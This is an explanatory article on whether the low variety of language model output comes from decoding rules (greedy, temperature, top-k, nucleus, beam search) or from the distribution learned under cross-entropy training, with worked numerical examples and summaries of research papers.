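# Does Low Variety in Language Model Output Come from Decoding or from the Learned Distribution?

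## What is the difference between a model's probabilities and the text it produces?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. A separate, much simpler procedure called decoding uses these probabilities to choose one word or fragment, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the procedure chooses a special end marker. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce their answers this way.

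Those answers often vary little. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 repeatedly replies "Valparaíso, Chile" when a user asks it to name a random city in the world, and that 59% of the stories in a dataset written with the older GPT-4 begin with "Once upon a time".

This kind of repetition can have two causes. The network may put nearly all of its probability on Valparaíso, so that even random sampling from its distribution returns that city nearly every time. Or the network may spread its probability over hundreds of cities, with Valparaíso slightly ahead at 5%, and the decoder may always pick the most probable one. The replies look the same in both cases, but fixing the first requires different training or a different prompt, while changing one decoder setting would fix the second.

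### From scores to probabilities

These fragments are called tokens. In English, most tokens are whole words, often with the space attached, but words in other languages are split more. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives the example of the German word *Trägheit* (inertia), which takes three tokens. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens or more.

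For each token the network outputs a score, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. Jurafsky and Martin work through the context "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words, whose logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function named softmax turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

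probability of a token = e^(its logit) ÷ sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

Here the four powers are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to about 7.49, so the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Softmax never returns exactly zero, so every token in the vocabulary has at least a small chance of coming next, even if it would be absurd in context. Much of decoding involves dealing with this tail of unlikely tokens.

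A whole text gets its probability from the chain rule, which multiplies the probability of each token given everything before it:

p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

In the textbook example, the network gives "the" a probability of 0.77 after "all", and "your" 0.17. The probability of "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, and that of "all your" is 0.44 × 0.17, or about 0.07. Nobody could list these probabilities for every possible text. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) counts roughly 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000. But the network can compute the probability of any one of them, and in that sense it defines a distribution over all of them. Here, "learned distribution" means the probabilities that a trained model assigns to next tokens, and through them to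 whole texts, before any decoding rule changes them.

A model's learned distribution depends on its training. Pretraining on enormous amounts of text produces a base model, which only predicts text. This training adjusts the model's weights to give more probability to the tokens that actually came next, as measured by a loss called cross-entropy. Developers then train the base model further on example answers, preferences between answers, and tasks with checkable solutions to produce a post-trained model, such as a chat assistant. Post-training changes the weights and therefore the probabilities, so a chat model has its own learned distribution. Decoding then selects tokens using that distribution, just as it does for a base model.

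### From probabilities to text

Aboulalaâ divides each decoding step into two parts. The decoder first transforms the probabilities or leaves them unchanged, then draws one token from the result. Aboulalaâ compares the probabilities to a stick cut into pieces, one per token, each as long as its token's probability. A dart thrown at the stick at random picks the next token. Temperature settings stretch some pieces and shrink others before the throw. Truncation rules such as nucleus sampling remove the shortest pieces and stretch the rest to fill the full length. Greedy decoding always takes the longest piece.

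Ancestral sampling draws each token from the model's own probabilities, without changing them. It is called ancestral because the decoder draws each token only after its "ancestors", the tokens before it. The chance of producing a particular text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, and by the chain rule that product is the probability the model assigns to the whole text. Sampling one token at a time therefore gives an exact draw from the model's distribution over whole texts, which matters a great deal for the question of variety.

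Change the probabilities at some step and this no longer holds. The outputs then follow a different distribution, which Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of decoding methods, keep apart from the model's own under the name "generation distribution". So anyone who wants to observe the learned distribution through samples, without some later correction, has to use ancestral sampling or a method mathematically equivalent to it. (Some methods speed up the computation and leave the distribution as it was.)

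The difference can be very large. Suppose a model generates ten tokens, and the most likely token has probability 0.50 at every step. Ancestral sampling produces the text made of all ten most likely tokens about once in a thousand tries (0.50^10 = 1/1024). Greedy decoding produces it every time. Someone who saw only greedy output would conclude that the model could produce only one text, even though the model gives that text a probability of about 0.1%.

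We can therefore learn little about variety from a single output, because the same text can appear whether the alternatives were plentiful or nearly absent. Users of commercial chatbots also usually don't know what rules the decoder followed. According to Aboulalaâ, the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set the temperature to 1.0 by default, which on its own leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the companies do not disclose the settings of their chat products. Aboulalaâ also reports that several frontier models now reject any attempt to change the sampling parameters.

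### Putting a number on variety

Suppose a model gives four possible next tokens, A to D, the probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The usual measure of how spread out such a distribution is goes by the name of entropy. It is the average surprise of an outcome, where the surprise of an outcome with probability p is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p:

H = 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.30 × 1.74 + 0.15 × 2.74 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 1.65 bits

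Four equally likely tokens would have an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four outcomes, and a single certain token would have an entropy of 0. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1.65 bits is 1.14 nats.) Many researchers convert entropy into an effective number of outcomes by raising 2 to the power of H. Here the result is 3.1, so the four unequal tokens offer about as much variety as 3.1 equally likely ones.

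When the outputs are numbers, variance is often the more natural measure. It is the average squared distance from the mean, so unlike entropy it depends on how far apart the answers are. Suppose the four tokens are the answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a survey scale, with the same probabilities in that order. The mean is 1.75 and the variance is 0.79. Swapping the probabilities of 2 and 4, so that 30% of the answers are 4, leaves the entropy at 1.65 bits but raises the variance to 1.79. A model can therefore match people on one measure and differ greatly from them on the other.

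For whole texts, with 10^470 candidates, nobody can add up the entropy term by term, so researchers estimate variety from samples and have to decide what counts as a difference. In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) measured the distance between pairs of outputs in three ways: by shared words, part-of-speech patterns and similarity of meaning. The choice of measure can change how varied the texts appear. In their human data, several people's stories for the same prompt differed a good deal in content but rather little in basic syntax.

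### Less variety than what?

Any claim that a model's output varies too little needs a reference distribution of human text or human answers to compare it with, because the right amount of entropy depends on the prompt. A question with one correct answer should produce almost none, while "name a random city" should produce a lot.

Giulianelli and colleagues used as their reference what several people produced for the same input, such as eleven translations of one sentence or six replies to one dialogue. People varied little when translating or simplifying a sentence and most in open-ended dialogue, so how much a model should vary depends on the task. Such data are expensive, and most texts exist in only one version, but the training text can serve as the reference instead if one pools over many contexts. Banayeeanzade and colleagues use an ideal in which all valid answers are equally desirable,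 and divide the effective number of valid outputs by the number of valid answers that exist. If the four tokens above are all valid, the score would be 3.1 out of 4, or 0.78. That standard suits a request for a random city but not an opinion poll in which 80% of the public agree, because an even spread of answers would then be an error.

A model's output may also show little variety compared with a population's answers but a normal amount compared with one person's. One person who answers the same question ten times will usually vary less than ten people who each answer it once. A model trained on text from millions of authors can reasonably represent the ten people, but whether it should depends on what the model is for.

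Given a reference distribution and a measure of variety, the total shortfall in variety is the sum of two gaps. The model gap is the variety of the reference distribution minus that of the learned distribution. The decoding gap is the variety of the learned distribution minus that of the decoded output. The table continues the invented example, with human answers somewhat more spread out than the model's probabilities.

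| Distribution | A | B | C | D | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers (the reference) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.85 |
| Learned distribution | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.65 |
| Output when the decoder drops token D | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0 | 1.43 |
| Output under greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the mild truncation in the third row, the model and the decoder each account for about 0.2 bits of the loss. Under greedy decoding, the model gap is still 0.2 bits, but the decoding gap grows to 1.65 bits. The model's share of the loss falls from about half to about a tenth, so we can't say whether language models lack variety without specifying the decoder. Real measurements can be split the same way. For the open model OLMo, *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) estimated an effective number of 338.6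 outputs for the training text, 297.3 under ancestral sampling and 218.9 under greedy decoding, which gives a model gap of about 41 and a decoding gap of about 78.

Either gap can be negative. A high temperature flattens the probabilities and can give the output more entropy than the learned distribution, and a poorly fitted model's distribution can be more spread out than that of human answers. If one gap is negative and the other positive, they can cancel, leaving the output with as much variety as human answers but the wrong mix of answers. Entropy would not reveal this, because a model that gave 0.40 to D and 0.10 to A would have the same entropy, 1.85 bits, as the human answers in the table.

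### Holding the prompt fixed

The learned distribution depends on the preceding text, so changing the prompt changes the distribution even when the weights and decoder stay the same. Chat products put a standing set of instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. The user doesn't see it, and Jurafsky and Martin mention that the one for Anthropic's Claude runs to thousands of tokens. The preceding text also includes earlier turns of the conversation, so if a user asks for a city ten times in one chat, each answer is drawn from a different distribution.

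How much the prompt matters depends on what one measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 versions of the prompt and 100 outputs for each combination of model and prompt. Differences between prompts explained 36.4% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, but only 4.2% of the variance in their number. Repeated sampling from the same model with the same prompt explained 10.6% of the variance in originality and 33.7% of the variance in number. The small effect of prompts on the number of ideas is unsurprising, since they were not worded to change it.

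The rest of the variance came from the choice of model (40.9% for originality and 51.3% for the number of ideas) and from particular pairings of model and prompt. But Haase and colleagues ran every model at its provider's default settings, so the percentages for choice of model combine the effects of the learned distribution and the decoder. To separate these effects, an experimenter has to keep the prompt the same word for word, change only the decoder, and collect many outputs with each decoder setting. Haase and colleagues warn that with one output per prompt, sampling noise can be mistaken for an effect of the prompt or the model.

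## Why does cross-entropy training push a model to cover what people write?

Changing the decoder doesn't change the learned distribution. How wide that distribution is depends on the training text and on the loss, the number that training reduces. For a base model the loss is cross-entropy, which usually penalizes a model much more for giving very little probability to something people write than for giving some probability to something they don't.

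### The loss as entropy plus a divergence

At each position in the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 nats for a probability of 0.5, 2.3 nats for 0.1 and 4.6 nats for 0.01. Cross-entropy is the average of these losses over the corpus.

Write p(x) for the share of cases in which token x follows a given context in the data, and q(x) for the model's probability. The average loss in that context is −Σ p(x) ln q(x), which splits into two parts:

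−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x) ÷ q(x)]

Training cannot change the first part, the entropy of the data, so lowering the loss means lowering the second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q departs from p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Researchers call this the forward KL because it averages over the data. The reverse KL swaps p and q, so it averages over the model's own output. Aboulalaâ also shows that the forward KL between whole texts is the sum of the forward KLs at each token, with each context weighted by how often it occurs. Fitting the next token in every context is therefore the same task as fitting whole texts.

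Cross-entropy loss is lowest when a model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. Suppose that after some context 70% of texts continue with "tea" and 30% with "coffee". A model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.7 and "coffee" 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 nats. Changing those probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 raises the loss to 0.76. If the training objective were instead to guess the next word correctly as often as possible, the best model would put all its probability on "tea". The common description of language models as trained to predict the most likely next word fits this accuracy objective rather than cross-entropy.

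### How a rare continuation keeps its probability

With cross-entropy, each training example raises the logit of the observed token in proportion to 1 minus the probability the model gave it, and lowers the logit of every other token in proportion to that token's probability (Ren, Wu and Zhu, *EMO*, 2023).

If a token follows a context in 1% of cases and the model gives it a probability of 1%, then over a hundred cases it gets one upward push of 0.99 and ninety-nine downward pushes of 0.01, which cancel. If its probability had fallen to 0.1%, the upward push would be about ten times as large as the downward pushes combined, and the probability would rise back toward 1%. A token that never follows the context gets only downward pushes, but these shrink along with its probability. At a probability of one in a million, each push is only a millionth, so training lowers the probability more and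 more slowly and never to zero.

Ren and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy favours recall (giving probability to what the data contain) over precision (withholding it from what they don't). They also object that the loss treats a good synonym of the observed word as no better than an absurd word. That is true of a single example, but the synonym will be the observed word in other, similar contexts, where training will raise its probability.

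If a model puts 3.5% of its probability on nonsense and is otherwise perfect, its average loss rises by 0.036 nats. The loss rises by the same amount if the model puts nothing on nonsense but gives only 0.01% to a continuation that occurs in 1% of cases. Each further hundredfold cut to that continuation's probability adds another 0.046 nats, and a probability of zero would make the loss infinite. This is why researchers describe the forward KL as mass-covering.

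The forward KL only weakly penalizes a model for putting probability outside the data, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) write in *MIXCE*. There is some penalty because probability given to nonsense is no longer available for real text. Aboulalaâ writes that there is no penalty, which is less accurate.

### A choice between two imperfect models

Suppose a story has two common continuations in the data and a third, garbled one that occurs 1% of the time. Only two models are available, and neither fits the data well.

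| | First continuation | Second continuation | Garbled continuation | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | | |
| Model A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 1.18 |

For model A, the forward KL is

0.495 ln(0.495 ÷ 0.98) + 0.495 ln(0.495 ÷ 0.01) + 0.01 ln(0.01 ÷ 0.01) = −0.34 + 1.93 + 0 = 1.59

The large middle term comes from the second continuation, which makes up nearly half of the data but gets almost no probability from model A. Model B gives each common continuation somewhat too little probability, which adds 0.25 nats to the sum for each. It gives the garbled text far too much, 0.40, but this lowers the sum by 0.04. Cross-entropy training would therefore favor model B.

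The reverse KL weights each log ratio by the model's own probability. For Model B, the garbled text alone adds 0.4 ln(0.4 ÷ 0.01), or 1.48 nats. Model A hardly ever produces the second continuation, so leaving it out adds almost nothing. The reverse KL is therefore lower for A, which concentrates on a single mode.

Model B has more variety than the data, with an effective number of 3.0 continuations against 2.1, but 40% of its samples are garbled. Greedy decoding would produce the garbled continuation every time, because it is B's most probable one. So a learned distribution can be too spread out even when the decoded output has no variety.

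*Explain in Your Own Words* (2026), a paper on distillation (training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher"), illustrates the same contrast with smooth curves. The teacher distribution has two peaks, and the student can form only one. Minimising the forward KL spreads the student over both peaks, while minimising the reverse KL fits it closely to one of them.

Pretraining can't use the reverse KL directly, because computing it requires the true probability of whatever the model produces, and a corpus contains only examples. Distillation can, because the teacher's probabilities are available. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) reports that, in simulations with a very simple language model, the reverse KL usually brought the student's entropy below the teacher's, but raised it above the teacher's when the student had too many contexts to fit or the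 teacher's distributions were very spread out. The mode-seeking label is even less reliable for reinforcement learning methods that use a KL penalty to keep a model close to its starting point. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the result there also depends on the reward, the starting model and the strength of the penalty.

### The direction matters only when the fit is imperfect

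If a third model had matched the data exactly, both divergences would have been zero for it, so it would have been the best choice under either one. Zucchet and Linderman add that when a model is already close to the target on every token, minimizing either divergence changes its weights in nearly the same way. The argument about covering therefore applies to whatever mismatch remains between the model and the data. Some mismatch remains because, as Aboulalaâ notes, a given network generally cannot represent the true distribution of language exactly.

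Zucchet and Linderman prove how this misfit affects entropy. When training has brought cross-entropy to a minimum,

average entropy of the model = average entropy of the data + remaining forward KL

The proof relies on the fact that training can multiply all the logits by a constant, which has the same effect as changing the temperature. When training reaches a minimum, slightly flattening or sharpening the probabilities can no longer lower the loss, and the equation follows from that condition.

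Model A, which is very overconfident, shows the effect. If training could only flatten or sharpen A, the version with the lowest loss would have probabilities 0.495, 0.2525 and 0.2525. That version is too uncertain. Its entropy is 1.04 nats, against 0.74 for the data, and the difference of 0.30 nats is exactly its forward KL.

The right-hand side of the equation is also the loss, so a fully trained model's entropy should equal its loss on the training data. This is easy to check because both numbers can be computed without knowing the true distribution. Zucchet and Linderman found a close match in several sizes of OLMo 2 and in Pythia, another family of open models, even though developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. They conclude that pretrained models tend to err by spreading probability outside the data rather than by putting too much on the most likely tokens.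 But the equation holds only on average over contexts, so a model can still be too narrow in some of them.

Cross-entropy pushes a model to match the variety in its training data, however small. If the story had continued the first way 98% of the time in that data, and each alternative way 1% of the time, model A would have fit perfectly and the same loss would have selected it. Zucchet and Linderman found that OLMo 2's entropy fell when its developers fine-tuned it on example answers, which vary little. Each text in a corpus also counts separately, whoever wrote it, so someone who posts a thousand comments has a thousand times the influence of someone who posts one. Zhang and colleagues point out that the model also has to cover any noise in the corpus.

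### Hedging as smoothing

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, offer a simple picture of the leaked probability. They treat the model as a mixture of two distributions:

model = λ × true distribution + (1 − λ) × nearly uniform distribution

Here λ is close to 1 and can differ between contexts. They reason that to get a low loss on unseen text, a model must either rule out only the words that can never follow a context, which is very hard, or keep a little probability on every word. Developers often train on each text only once, so nearly every training step uses new text, and spreading probability this way lowers the loss.

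With λ at 0.97 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each impossible token gets a probability of only 0.0000006, but together they get about 3%. Aboulalaâ uses the same 3% to show that the chance of drawing 500 tokens without one from this tail is 0.97^500, or about one in four million.

Older language models had such smoothing by design. A 5-gram model counts which word follows each sequence of four words, and its builders added a little probability to unseen words so that new text would not get an infinite loss. When Hewitt and colleagues generated text from a 5-gram model smoothed with a uniform distribution, the text turned into nonsense as soon as sampling picked a word outside the counts. The next word then had to follow a sequence absent from the training data, so it came from the smoothing alone. Neural networks generalise far better to unfamiliar contexts, so the example shows how smoothing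 can derail text but not how large the effect is in modern models.

If this account is right, some of the entropy that truncation removes comes from smoothing, which gives probability to words people would not write, and the rest comes from rare words that people do use. The decoding gap includes both as lost variety, although only the second is a loss compared with human text. No rule based on probability alone can separate the two perfectly, since a rare but good word may have the same probability as an absurd one.

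Hewitt and colleagues call the mixture an idealisation and are least confident in their assumption that contexts with many possible continuations contain less smoothing. The nearly uniform part is also a simplification, because networks give extra probability to text that resembles what they saw in training. Much of that text is good, and a model that gave probability only to sentences from its corpus could never write a new one.

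Zhang and colleagues tested a related idea by changing the loss. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on three kinds of English text, using either ordinary cross-entropy or a mixture of cross-entropy and an approximation of its reverse. With ancestral sampling, text from the mixed-loss models was closer to human text in diversity, and human judges preferred it. With nucleus sampling and a well-tuned p, the two sets of models did about equally well, but the best p was closer to 1 for the mixed-loss models, meaning they needed less truncation. This is consistent with the idea that truncation normally corrects a fault left by cross-entropy training. The mixture matters because, according to Zhang and colleagues, a model trained to convergence on reverse cross-entropy alone would produce only the single most likely text for each prompt.

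### Good coverage without low cross-entropy

A model can have a high cross-entropy because it gives every response slightly too little probability or because it misses a few responses completely. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, separate these cases with a measure called the coverage profile. The coverage profile at N is the chance that a response drawn at random from the data is at least N times as probable in the data as in the model. A low value is good because it means the model seriously underrates few of the responses people give.

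The forward KL is the average logarithm of that same ratio, so a few extreme cases can dominate it. Suppose that one response in a thousand is "yes" and the rest are "no". A training set of 500 responses has a 61% chance of containing no "yes". A model that copies the observed frequencies from such a set gives "yes" a probability of zero, so its forward KL is infinite even though it misses only 0.1% of responses.

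A low forward KL guarantees some coverage. Chen and colleagues prove an inequality which implies that a model with a forward KL of 1 nat over whole responses underrates at most 17% of them by a factor of 1,000 or more. But small errors add up over a long text. At 0.05 nats per token, a response of 500 tokens has a forward KL of 25 nats, and the inequality no longer limits the share of responses that the model underrates this badly.

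Their main theorem gives a better guarantee. For the model with the lowest cross-entropy on the training data, the coverage profile improves as the data grow, at a rate that does not depend explicitly on the length of the text. The reason is again the logarithm in the loss. When a model gives a training response only 1/N of its true probability, its loss on that response is about ln N higher than the true distribution's, so a model that did this for many responses could not have had the lowest loss.

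The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task, the forward KL fell throughout training while coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage also better predicted whether at least one of many sampled answers would be correct. A developer who picks the version of a model with the lowest cross-entropy may therefore lose some rare but valuable answers.

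The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true distribution exactly. Real models generally can't, and Chen and colleagues have only partial results without that assumption. The theorem is also about the model that best fits the training data. When Chen and colleagues analysed stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method on which real training is based, coverage again depended on the length of the text.

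Coverage in this sense is also weaker than variety. Suppose people give a certain answer 1% of the time, and the model makes it 900 times less likely. The answer counts as covered at N = 1,000, but it would appear only about once in 90,000 samples. A developer who can draw and check huge numbers of answers may still find it, but someone who reads twenty will almost certainly not see it.

### What the loss predicts about a base model

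For a base model trained on varied text, nothing in the loss favours a collapse onto a few common outputs. Under ancestral sampling, the model's next-token entropy should on average be slightly higher than that of the data. Zucchet and Linderman report that larger models have lower entropy. These models also have lower loss, so their entropy is falling towards that of the data, and the decline does not in itself mean that they have lost human variety.

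The prediction doesn't apply to whole texts. Zucchet and Linderman's equation describes next tokens in contexts taken from the training data, whereas a model generating text continues its own output. The extra entropy may also consist of odd word choices rather than different ideas. A model can therefore have too much entropy per token and still produce a less varied set of texts, which may be why Wu and Farnia found a positive model gap for OLMo under ancestral sampling.

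The loss also barely constrains a model's answers to unusual prompts, because it weights each context by its frequency in the corpus. Very few documents contain a request to name a random city followed by an answer, so a model could put 90% of its probability on Valparaíso after such a request with almost no effect on its average loss. The spread of its answers to such prompts depends mainly on how it generalises from other text.

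## How much variety do greedy, low-temperature and nucleus decoding remove?

Greedy decoding removes all the variety in the learned distribution for a given prompt, because it produces the same text every time. Low temperatures and nucleus sampling remove a moderate amount at each token, between 0.2 and 0.5 bits in the example below, but these losses add up over a text of a few hundred tokens.

### What each rule does to the probabilities

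In the earlier example, the four tokens A to D have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, with an entropy of 1.65 bits. Greedy decoding always picks A. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats this as sampling from a distribution that puts all its probability on one token, which makes greedy decoding easy to compare with the random methods.

Temperature sampling divides every logit by a number T before applying softmax:

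probability of a token at temperature T = e^(its logit ÷ T) ÷ sum of e^(logit ÷ T) over all tokens

This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the power is 2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.365, so the new probabilities are 0.685, 0.247, 0.062 and 0.007. Token A goes from ten times as probable as D to a hundred times. At T = 0.1, A's probability is 99.4%. As T approaches zero, temperature sampling turns into greedy decoding, which is why people also call greedy decoding "temperature 0".

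*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* derives greedy decoding and temperature sampling from a single objective, the expected score of the chosen token plus a second term. When the second term is the entropy multiplied by the temperature T, the distribution that maximizes the objective is the one temperature sampling uses. At T = 0 the entropy term vanishes, so the best distribution puts all its probability on the top token, as greedy decoding does.

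Truncation rules drop some tokens and divide the probability of each remaining token by the total probability of those kept. Top-k sampling, as *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* (2025) describes it, keeps the k most probable tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, or top-p, which lets the number of tokens vary. The decoder keeps tokens in order from most to least probable until their total probability reaches p. With p = 0.9, A and B reach only 0.80, so the decoder also keeps C, which brings the total to 0.95.

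| Decoding rule | A | B | C | D | Entropy (bits) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling (T = 1) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 1.65 | 3.1 |
| T = 2 | 0.379 | 0.294 | 0.208 | 0.120 | 1.89 | 3.7 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0 | 1.43 | 2.7 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.247 | 0.062 | 0.007 | 1.17 | 2.2 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
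| T = 0.5, then top-p 0.9 | 0.735 | 0.265 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 1.8 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Combining two rules can remove more variety than either does alone. After sharpening at T = 0.5, A and B together have more than 90% of the probability, so nucleus sampling drops C as well as D. Users can combine rules without noticing. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Truncation Blind Spot* that default settings in the software they used for their main experiment could add truncation on top of the rule they had chosen.

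How much variety a decoding rule removes also depends on the context. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely to come next, the entropy is about 10 bits. Top-k with k = 50 cuts this to 5.6 bits, while top-p with p = 0.9 keeps 900 tokens and 9.8 bits. When one token has most of the probability, nucleus sampling can remove more than top-k. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of "My name", after which GPT-2 assigns "is" a probability of 0.96. With p = 0.95, the nucleus contains only "is", so the decoder can't produce "My name was", which is also valid.

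Beam search tries to find a text with a high probability as a whole. As Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) describe it in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, the decoder holds k partial texts, extends each with every token in the vocabulary, and keeps the k most probable results. It repeats this until all k texts have ended or reached a length limit, and usually returns the most probable one. With k = 1, this is greedy decoding.

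Suppose a story opens with "Yesterday" (probability 0.6) or "Once" (0.4). "Yesterday" is followed by one of two equally likely words, so each of those two-word openings has a probability of 0.30. "Upon" follows "Once" 90% of the time, so "Once upon" has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding picks "Yesterday", while beam search with a beam of two keeps both first words and finds "Once upon". Like greedy decoding, beam search involves no random draws, so it returns the same text every time.

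### The most probable text is often a strange one

For long texts, the single most probable output is usually not representative of the learned distribution, so greedy decoding and beam search may not show what the model typically produces.

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, because heads is the more likely result of each flip. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but there are about 10^28 such sequences. About 97% of runs have between 50 and 70 heads, while the chance of 100 heads is 0.6^100, or less than one in 10^22.

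Greedy decoding would produce 100 heads in every run of 100 flips. Lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 has a similar but milder effect, raising the chance of heads from 60% to 69% per flip. The original coin gives 60 heads or fewer in slightly more than half of all runs, but the coin at T = 0.5 does so in only about 3%.

Translation models have a similar problem. Meister and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Stahlberg and Byrne in which an exact search for the most probable translation returned an empty text for more than half of the inputs. Each added token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so an empty text can be more probable than every full translation even if the model gives it only a small probability.

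Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, measured how often ancestral sampling produced these empty translations. They trained models to translate German, Nepali and Sinhala to and from English, and drew 1,000 samples for each input sentence. When the inputs came from the same source as the training data, 7% to 29% of them, depending on the language pair, produced at least one empty translation. Those inputs produced an average of 1.2 empty translations per 1,000 samples.

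Eikema and Aziz also compared ancestral samples and beam search outputs with human translations of held-out sentences. The samples came fairly close to the human translations in length, word choice and word order. Beam search outputs were usually shorter, and their words and word pairs matched the training data less well. Eikema and Aziz concluded that the decoder was at least partly responsible for such faults. Earlier researchers had blamed the models' design or training, but nearly all of them had looked only at beam search outputs.

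Beam search outputs were often rare under the model's distribution. On new test sentences between English and German, the beam search translation appeared among 1,000 samples for 44% to 49% of inputs. For Nepali and Sinhala, which had little training data, it appeared for only 5% to 8%. The distributions for these languages were so flat that the distinct translations in 1,000 samples together covered less than 1% of the probability on average. For most of those sentences, all 1,000 samples were different. Beam search still returned one translation per sentence, without showing how many others were about as likely under the model.

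### Small cuts add up over a text

A low temperature makes unlikely texts rarer but still possible, whereas truncation rules out any text that contains even one dropped token. This has a large effect on long texts. If 5% of the tokens people write fall outside the nucleus, each independently of the others, only about 1 in 28,500 human texts of 200 tokens could still be generated (0.95^200).

The 5% is realistic. Garcés Arias and colleagues ran 5,261 human texts (fiction, Wikipedia articles and news) through five open models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 3, and counted how often the decoder would have dropped the writer's next token. The last column below is calculated from their averages, using the same independence assumption.

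| Truncation rule | Human tokens dropped | Chance that a 200-token human text stays possible |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.99 | 0.8% | 0.20 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 3.9% | 0.0004 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8.0% | 0.00000006 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% | 0.00000005 |

People chose the model's most probable token, the one greedy decoding (k = 1) always picks, only 49.5% of the time.

The independence assumption is probably wrong, which is why Garcés Arias and colleagues warn against using token rates to infer what happens to whole passages. Rare words may cluster in certain texts. If the decoder dropped 10% of the tokens in half of all texts and none in the other half, the average would still be 5%, but half of the texts would remain possible. Even when the decoder rules out a text's exact wording, it may still allow a paraphrase that expresses the same ideas.

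Some of the loss affects content, though. In an analysis of three GPT-2 models, Garcés Arias and colleagues found that top-k with k = 50 dropped 24.4% of the tokens in content words such as nouns and verbs, but only 2.7% of those in function words such as "the" and "of". Grammar usually leaves few options for a function word, while a writer may have hundreds of nouns to choose from.

Rules that set a minimum probability for each token drop fewer of the tokens people use than nucleus sampling does. One such rule, epsilon sampling, drops every token below a fixed probability. With a minimum of 0.0003, it kept 91 candidates on average and dropped 4.2% of human tokens. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 kept a similar number, 86, but dropped 8.8%. A fixed minimum allows many candidates where many words are plausible, which is where people's choices are hardest to predict.

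### Sharpening tokens is different from sharpening texts

A low temperature does not favor probable texts in the same way that it favors probable tokens. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call the assumption that it does a common misconception. Sharpening the distribution over whole texts would require raising the probability of each complete text to the power 1/T and rescaling once, over all possible texts.

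*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) uses an example of four texts, two beginning with X and two with Y, to prove that the two can differ.

| Text | Model's probability | T = 0.5 at each token | T = 0.5 over whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, first ending | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| X, second ending | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Y, first ending | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
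| Y, second ending | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| All texts that begin with X | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.86 | 1.66 | 1.59 |

X and Y are equally likely as first tokens, so no temperature applied at that step can favor either. But sharpening the distribution over whole texts favors X, because the most probable of the four texts begins with X.

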